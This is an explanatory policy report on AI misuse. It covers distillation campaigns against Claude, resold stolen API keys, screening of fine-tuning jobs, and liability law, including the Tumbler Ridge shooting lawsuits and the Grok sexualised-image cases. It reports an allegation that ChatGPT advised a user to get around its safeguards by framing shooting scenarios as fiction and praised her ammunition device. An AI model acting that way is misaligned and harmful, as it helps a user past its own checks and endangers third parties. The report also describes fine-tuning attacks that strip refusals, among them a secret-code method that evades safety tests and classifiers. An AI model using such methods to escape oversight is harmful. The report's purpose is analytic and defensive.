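On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this kind of use.

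| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata leading to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
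| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would not be unusual for a busy software developer. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for the same narrow requests across many accounts. One typical prompt, which looked harmless on its own, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, which would give a student model worked examples to learn from.

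The companies reached Claude through resellers who run large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

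In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told US senators of 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, which might be enough to detect such an account by volume alone.

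Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when China's state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic also describes distillation as a normal way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models, but it objects to the fake accounts and the use of Claude to build competing products.

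The argument grew in July, when White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, for its new Kimi K3. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports China's reply that its AI industry had progressed independently. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's public release on July 1 and K3's launch. Other AI experts complained that US officials had given no evidence.

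The joke is a good answer to the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's outputs, but a weaker one to the claim that it used some of them, because developers can add such examples in the last weeks of training, and Fable 5 had first launched in June. According to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, also denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture. The article reports that OpenAI's Dean Ball, who criticised K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

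NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a September advisory, supports the accusation about Fable and K3. It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. However, some of its details conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those models until later that year, and R1 came out in early 2025.

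Anthropic's account of who collected its outputs is fairly strong, since it rests on several kinds of evidence, and in some cases other companies saw the same actors. But outsiders can't inspect the metadata, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It's also impossible to tell from a traffic log how much a rival model gained. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 300 million tokens. That is tiny compared with the trillions used in a model's basic training, but could be substantial in the later stage that teaches it to reason. Testing for radioactivity can't settle the dispute over K3, because Anthropic only began watermarking Claude's text in August.

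The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with the traffic of a whole company. They also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers so that the replies are less useful for training. This seems risky, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies say the distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

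### Stolen keys and resold access

Resellers also serve people who want abusive images. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content through its Azure OpenAI service. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites where customers had exposed them.

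Microsoft calls the group behind this Storm-2139. According to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and the buyers made sexual images, often of celebrities who had not consented. The sellers also gave detailed instructions for producing forbidden content.

Such groups typically use a reverse proxy, a program that receives each buyer's request, attaches a stolen key and forwards it to the provider. The provider's log then shows the victim's key and the proxy's internet address. The log can also include the request itself, but only the reseller might have a record of who the buyer was. Microsoft's complaint alleges that one defendant's proxy used what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so no single provider would have seen the whole operation.

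In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, which let it seize a website the group relied on. Members then began to blame one another, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers information about the others. In February 2025, the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer cases to the police.

The lawsuit affected people whom a ban on the stolen keys would not have affected. Microsoft also believes the lawsuit deterred others, but the angry messages show only that the group noticed it. A lasting fall in the use of stolen keys across several providers would be better evidence of deterrence.

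Stealing keys has since become more automated. Anthropic describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Customers can limit the damage by keeping keys out of apps, setting a spending limit and restricting each key to their own servers' addresses. Providers can look for abrupt changes in how a key is used, such as when one previously used only to summarise invoices is used from another country to generate sexual images.

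### Screening fine-tuning jobs

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and runs the result. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, the provider can log every request and delete the fine-tuned model. But the customer may use the examples to train away the model's refusals.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary data could weaken a model's safeguards somewhat, so a customer may weaken them by accident.

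The provider should first use software to screen every uploaded example. If someone hid ten harmful examples among 10,000, a reviewer who read 200 at random would have an 82% chance of seeing none of them. After training, the provider can send a fixed set of harmful requests to both the original and the new model and compare how often each refuses. The ordinary classifiers should then keep checking the new model's traffic.

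In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 a secret code through fine-tuning examples that individually looked harmless. The model still refused harmful requests in plain English, as it should in a safety test, but obeyed them 99% of the time when they were written in the code. This one method evaded safety tests, inspection of the training data, and classifiers on inputs and outputs.

A provider could reject training data that its reviewers can't read, but this would also exclude some legitimate data, such as protein sequences and machine logs. A less drastic precaution would be to let only verified customers fine-tune the most capable models.

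### Licences, hosting sites and the point of harm

When nobody can monitor a model or recognise its output, the publisher may still be able to enforce its licence. Many open-weight licences forbid fraud, harassment or other listed uses. This gives the publisher grounds to act against an identifiable company that breaks the terms, and an ownership mark can help prove which model the company is using. Licences do little to stop anonymous fraudsters, and permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 don't restrict what people use the model for.

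Sites that host models can remove those that break their rules and ban the people who upload them. A site can recognise an exact copy of a removed model by its hash, but even slight fine-tuning changes the hash, so finding altered copies requires comparing the weights. Removal makes a model harder to find, which may stop casual users, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

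The remaining checks take place where the harm appears. A bank can hold an unusual payment and check whether an email came from the domain in its sender address. A social network can match uploads against fingerprints of known abusive images, and a chemical supplier can ask why a new customer wants the ingredients of a nerve agent. These checks work the same way whether the offender used a hosted model, a private copy or no AI at all. They will catch some misuse that every provider missed, but often only after the victim has received the email or the image has begun to spread.

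## Who is liable when a model is misused

Tracing a harmful output to an account may lead to the owner's prosecution, but it doesn't guarantee the victim compensation. A fraudster who uses a model to write fake bank emails, for example, may live abroad or have no money. The companies that built and adapted the model are easier to find and better able to pay, so victims increasingly sue them instead.

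### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by being less careful than a reasonable company, and that the breach caused the harm. The general kind of harm must also have been foreseeable. Suppose the writing app's maker received 30 complaints about one user's fake bank emails and left the account open. Someone who fell for the next email would have a good argument on breach and foreseeability.

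Product liability depends on the condition of the product and, in principle, not on how careful the manufacturer was. The claimant must prove that a defect caused the harm. In the United States, the defect can be a manufacturing error, a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. To prove a dangerous design, claimants in many states must identify a reasonable alternative design, such as one that includes a classifier a competitor already uses.

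American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. People who sue chatbot companies therefore usually challenge the system's design, not just a particular reply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

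A third party's crime makes both kinds of claim harder to win. People generally have no legal duty to prevent someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, or helped create the danger. The defendant can also argue that the criminal's decision was the real cause of the harm. This argument is weak if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the key to someone's house can't simply blame the burglar. In product liability, the equivalent question is whether the manufacturer should have designed the product to withstand foreseeable misuse.

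Some claimants allege that the company aided and abetted the crime, which requires proving more than that the crime was foreseeable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social networks had helped the terrorist group ISIS by letting its supporters use their services, because the companies had not knowingly and substantially assisted the attack at issue. A chatbot that gives one user tailored advice is less passive than a social network, but the claimant still has to prove what the company knew, and the chatbot's reply is poor evidence of that if no employee has read it.

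| Defendant | What the claimant has to prove | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Misuser | They made or used the content, and intended the deception or harm | Identifying them and collecting the money |
| Deployer | It ignored a foreseeable danger in its app, or the app was defective | It may reasonably have relied on the provider's safeguards |
| Provider | It owed a duty to a stranger and breached it, or its system was defective | The user's crime came between the model and the harm |
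| Company that fine-tuned the model | Its changes weakened a safeguard or added a danger, and this caused the harm | Showing that the original model would have refused |
| Publisher of an open-weight model | It should have foreseen the misuse and could have reduced the risk before release | It had no control over the model afterwards |
| Platform that spread the output | It helped create the content, or breached a duty to remove it | Legal immunity for what users post |

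More than one party may be liable for the same harm. A contract can determine whether the deployer recovers its losses from the provider, but it can't remove the rights of a victim who never signed it.

American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence or product liability cases. Someone who loses their savings to a phishing email written with a model therefore has a weaker claim against the model's provider than someone who suffers a physical injury.

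### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert the police, but the company decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI's policy was to contact the police about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it judged that the account did not meet that standard. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

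On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded others and shot herself.

Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its criteria for contacting the police. It no longer required a user to discuss a target, a method and a time before it would report them. OpenAI said it would have reported the June account under the new rules. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Newsday reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

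The policy change doesn't prove that the old policy was negligent. US evidence rules generally prevent claimants from using a later safety improvement as evidence of earlier fault, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make improvements.

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI in March, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). They also want a court order requiring OpenAI to keep out users whose accounts it has closed for violent misuse. In April, families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco, alleging negligence and a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public (2026).

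Another 30 lawsuits followed in early September, which Eby blamed on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). By then OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia announced its own lawsuit on September 21 (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026).

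OpenAI argues that the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting belong in British Columbia. According to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), it says that the witnesses and records are there and that the cases involve local policing, mental health care and gun regulation. In another motion, OpenAI denies that it had any legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. According to IT之家, OpenAI filed this motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on December 7.

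Both sides rely on the chat logs. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fiction. It also reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements to it. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It adds that her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about a stricter new version.

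The 1,800 refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked. They could also help the plaintiffs, because they suggest that OpenAI's systems had many chances to detect a persistent pattern. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a reasonable provider would have connected the refusals and acted on them.

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the logs entirely secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed narrow redactions, including advice on weapons and explosives. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. The ruling doesn't settle whether the Act protects prompts and replies, as Pfefferkorn argues, or whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

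### Whether a flag creates a duty to act

The comparison with psychotherapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The duty arose from the therapist's relationship with the patient.

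OpenAI can point out that it did not treat Van Rootselaar. The plaintiffs can answer that the company had a continuing relationship with a user it had already judged dangerous enough to ban. They can also argue, without relying on the comparison, that if ChatGPT helped her prepare, OpenAI contributed to the danger rather than merely failing to prevent it.

A flag in a log doesn't create a legal duty by itself, but if a court finds that a duty exists, the flag is evidence that the company could have foreseen the harm. An automated score that nobody read is weak evidence, since most flags on a large service may be false alarms. A human review followed by a ban is much stronger evidence. OpenAI may therefore have an easier defense in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues in that case that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's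 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

If only providers that look for danger can be liable for ignoring it, a provider might prefer not to look. Courts can reduce this incentive by asking what a reasonable provider would have discovered. They could also give some credit to a provider that investigated in good faith and reached a defensible conclusion that later proved wrong.

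### Wider reporting to the police

The argument for wider reporting is that the provider may hold a warning that nobody else has, while the police may have the information needed to interpret it. Canadian police had visited the Van Rootselaar home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it, so a report about violent chats might have meant more to them than to an OpenAI reviewer. In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), former OpenAI investigator Tim Marple says Tumbler Ridge shows the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

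The main argument against reporting users to the police is that most reports would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom will commit a serious attack this year. If its reviewers report 5,000 accounts, including eight of the ten, only one report in 625 concerns a real attacker. Some of the others may be novelists, or may be asking for help with violent thoughts they don't want to act on. An unnecessary visit by armed police could be dangerous, and fear of one could stop people from seeking help.

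In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, where it applies, lets a provider disclose messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone with death or serious injury. Federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but not to search for it. A law that forced providers to search private chats could weaken prosecutions, because courts might treat the providers as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant.

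A narrower duty seems more practical than a duty to report every flag. It could apply when a trained reviewer concludes that a threat is serious and credible, even if the user hasn't named a target or date. Reports could go to a specialist team that can contact mental health services as well as the police. Companies would need legal protection for honest mistakes. They should also publish how many reports they make and how many prove useful.

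### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly includes software and AI systems, even those used over the internet. The maker of a defective product must pay for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data.

The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the phishing victim can't use it to recover stolen savings. They would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases. The new Directive's preamble states that information is not a product. A person injured with a chatbot's help may therefore have a better chance if they blame its safeguards rather than the information it provided,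 though courts will have to decide how to distinguish the information from the product.

The rules on evidence matter a great deal for logs:

- If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, with limits to protect trade secrets.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
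- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The provider can rebut these presumptions. Suppose a chatbot gives a user instructions for a weapon and the user injures a neighbour. The neighbour might use news reports of similar replies to make the claim plausible, and then obtain the conversation and test results from the provider. The provider could respond with evidence that the user had already obtained the same instructions elsewhere.

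The attacker's crime doesn't reduce what the company owes the neighbour if a defect in the product also caused the injury. But the neighbour must first prove that the product was defective, with the help of the presumptions if they apply. A successful jailbreak doesn't automatically make a product defective, because the test is whether the product provides the safety the public is entitled to expect.

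A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it becomes liable as its manufacturer. This could cover a company that fine-tunes away a model's refusals and sells the result. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in the software.

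### Changed purposes and fines under the AI Act

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on a provider's regulatory duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants with a general chatbot.

The original provider must normally give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A ban in the terms of use can therefore protect the original provider, but it might not defeat a compensation claim if the provider knew that customers were ignoring the ban.

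Article 25 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover most criminal misuse. A fraudster who uses a writing app for phishing doesn't become its provider, because phishing isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model falls under a different rule. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few companies fine-tune on that scale, so most remain outside this rule even if they remove the model's safeguards.

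A company that breaks the marking and labelling rules in Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A large company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, and a small or medium-sized one with €20 million a fine of up to €600,000. Authorities must consider matters such as the seriousness of the breach and whether it was deliberate when they set the fine, and the victim receives none of the money.

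### Section 230 and the First Amendment

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a fraudster posts an AI-generated picture on a social network, Section 230 usually protects the network against a claim based on that post. But a company loses this protection for content it helped create or develop.

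This exception is a serious problem for AI providers, because their models write the text or draw the picture. A provider could argue that the user supplied the idea and the facts. This argument is stronger when the model corrects the spelling of a defamatory letter than when it writes one from a short request. The Supreme Court has never decided how Section 230 applies to generative AI. A claim that a provider should have reported a dangerous user also concerns the provider's own conduct, so Section 230 may not block that claim even if it blocks claims about the chatbot's replies.

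Companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting has told the court that free speech doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn users of its dangers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated lawsuits by eight more states in October. Consumer protection laws can make it easier for states to challenge misleading safety claims, because they often don't have to prove that the product caused a particular person's injury.

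### Grok's sexualised images

Grok tests the limits of Section 230 because the same business supplied the model and ran the platform. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok's own account posted many of the results publicly. Such a picture is much harder to describe as somebody else's content than an image that a user made elsewhere and uploaded.

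Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualised images of her. Her lawyers argued that Grok was not a reasonably safe product and was a public nuisance. Another woman filed a proposed class action in California that month. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI over sexual images that someone allegedly made from their photographs with a third-party app that used Grok. Their case raises the question of how far a provider must supervise its deployers.

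California's attorney general and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations in January. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features. Irish privacy regulators and French prosecutors also investigated.

X restricted the feature within weeks. If xAI disputed that a safer design was possible, the victims could cite the restriction to show that it was, but US evidence rules would generally prevent them from using it to prove that the earlier design was defective. A watermark would have added little for images that Grok's account posted openly. Logs could show who requested the images and whether xAI's systems had raised an alarm.

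The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal helps victims more quickly than a lawsuit, but only after someone has published the image.

### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article on the news site Transformer. This rule concerns loss of control more than misuse. It might cover an agent that breaks into another company's network when its user asked only for a routine software test. It would not obviously cover a phishing email, because the model does what the fraudster wants.

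The AI LEAD Act would come closer to covering misuse. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue when those systems cause harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Under the text on congress.wiki, a claimant alleging a defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. The user's crime would still make it harder to determine what caused the harm.

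In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on the final wording, it could therefore create one basis for suing a company and remove others.

Liability provisions have been hard to pass at state level too. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that included liability for developers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the state's 2025 AI safety law passed after legislators dropped its liability provisions. Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

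### Missing logs and weak watermarks

Failing to log can be a breach of duty if a law requires the log or if reasonable companies in the same position keep one. The claimant still has to prove that a log would have prevented the harm. If a fraudster sent one email five minutes after opening an account, a log would probably have helped only after the harm was done. The claim is much stronger if the fraud continued for two months and an ordinary review of the log would have exposed it in the first week.

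In US federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, including logs, once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses them, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case, but can tell a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion after 30 days, before anyone complained, would not normally meet that test. The EU's new Directive leaves similar uncertainty about deleted logs, because its disclosure rule covers evidence the company still has.

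A missing watermark can lead to a fine under the AI Act, but compensation depends on causation. Suppose a scammer uses an unmarked AI-generated video of a company director to obtain a payment. The victim must show that a watermark would probably have prevented the loss. If there was a 70% chance that the watermark would have survived, a 30% chance that someone would then have checked it, and an 80% chance that they would have stopped the payment in time, the chance that it would have prevented the loss is about 17%. Civil courts in the United States normally require more than 50%.

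It is hard to sue a provider over a weak watermark, because no known watermark resists every capable attacker, so the removal of one doesn't prove that its designer was careless. The claimant would need to show that a better method was available at a reasonable cost, or that the provider skipped ordinary tests. The provider is at greater legal risk if it promised that the mark would survive screenshots but knew from its own tests that it usually didn't, because the customer could then sue over the false promise.

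### False accusations based on a mark

The person who makes a false accusation is usually the first to be held liable for it. If a newspaper reports that a photographer faked a picture because a detector found a watermark, the photographer may be able to sue for defamation. They would need to prove that the newspaper made a false and damaging statement of fact and, in most cases, that it was at least careless. The accusation may be false even if the detector did find a watermark.

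Schools and employers can also face claims for unfair treatment. In early 2026, a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had punished for using AI after Turnitin's detector flagged his essay. That detector analysed writing style instead of looking for a watermark, but in either case an institution should tell the person what the evidence is and let them answer it before deciding.

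A detector's provider may be liable if it misled people about the detector's accuracy. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI text detector as 98% accurate. The agency said tests on general text had found only 53% accuracy. A provider that reports "a mark consistent with our model" along with the error rate is much less exposed to liability than one that reports "fake". Anyone who forged the mark would also be liable, but the victim may be unable to identify them.

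### Logs and detector results in court

Before a US court admits a log, the party offering it must show that the log is authentic. A qualified person can certify how the system produced the record, and a matching hash can show that a copy is identical to the original. A company can usually use a log as a business record if it made the log routinely at the time of the events. The user's own prompts are normally admissible against that user, who can still argue that somebody else was using the account.

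A hash chain makes it easier to answer a claim that the company altered the log. EU law also presumes that a "qualified" electronic time stamp, one from an approved service, gives the correct time and that the data hasn't changed since. Neither proves that the original entry was true, and courts can go badly wrong on this point. In Britain's Post Office scandal, more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted in cases that relied on faulty records from an accounting system called Horizon. English courts generally presumed at the time that computers worked correctly unless someone produced evidence that they hadn't.

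Detector results need more explanation than logs. Under US federal rules, an expert must use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Judges often consider the method's known error rate and whether it has been tested, independently reviewed and accepted by other experts. An expert testifying about a watermark should have test results from similar material at the threshold the detector used, and should explain who had access to the key. A provider that wants to keep its detector secret may struggle to provide this information.

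In August 2025, the US federal judiciary proposed a rule that would apply standards similar to those for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. A court should not treat a detector's false positive rate as the probability that the accused is innocent, because that probability also depends on the other evidence. A match may be strong enough to justify asking a provider for records but far too weak to convict anyone.

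### Strict liability, negligence and safe harbours

Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it was careful, whereas under negligence it must pay only if it wasn't. A safe harbour protects a company that meets a defined standard from some or all claims.

Suppose a provider faces a 10% chance each year of a misuse case that causes $50 million of harm, an expected loss of $5 million. An abuse detection system that costs $2 million a year would cut the chance to 4% and the expected loss to $2 million. A reasonable company would buy it, because it prevents $3 million of expected harm for $2 million. Under negligence, a company that bought the system would probably owe nothing for the remaining cases, and the victims would bear those losses. Under strict liability, the company would bear them, but it would still be $1 million a year better off on average with the system.

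This calculation changes if victims can rarely prove which model caused the harm. If they can prove it only a quarter of the time, a strictly liable provider expects to pay $1.25 million a year without the system. With the system, it expects to pay $500,000 in compensation plus $2 million for the system, so it would save money by doing nothing. Logs and watermarks are even less attractive to the provider because they help victims prove their case.

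| Rule | Incentive to log | Incentive to look for abuse | Incentive to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Weak or negative, unless missing records count against the company | Strong if victims can trace the harm | Weak or negative, for the same reason as logging |
| Negligence | Mixed, because a log can prove either care or carelessness | Strong up to what a reasonable company would do, but knowledge of a danger can increase liability | Strong if a law or normal practice requires marking |
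| Safe harbour | As strong as the standard | As strong as the standard, with little reward for doing more | As strong as the standard |

Liability works better alongside separate duties to log use and mark outputs, or with a presumption against providers that can't produce records they should have kept. The presumption must not apply every time a provider keeps records only briefly, or providers would have a reason to store everyone's private conversations indefinitely.

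Since 2018, an Ohio safe harbour law has let a company sued over a data breach defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised security framework. A similar rule for AI misuse could encourage small companies to adopt basic measures, because they would know in advance what standard they had to meet. But if the standard were weak, a company could meet it on paper and then have no financial reason to improve.

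Critics are wary of giving companies too much protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that making companies liable for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would attach real consequences to their other obligations. It notes that somebody still has to turn this principle into a workable standard.

A better safe harbour would depend on measured results, such as a detector's catch rate at a fixed false positive rate, and require regular retesting. It should also exclude specific dangers the provider already knew about. A provider could then rely on it after missing one harmful conversation among millions, but not after its reviewers had identified a serious threat and unreasonably ignored it.
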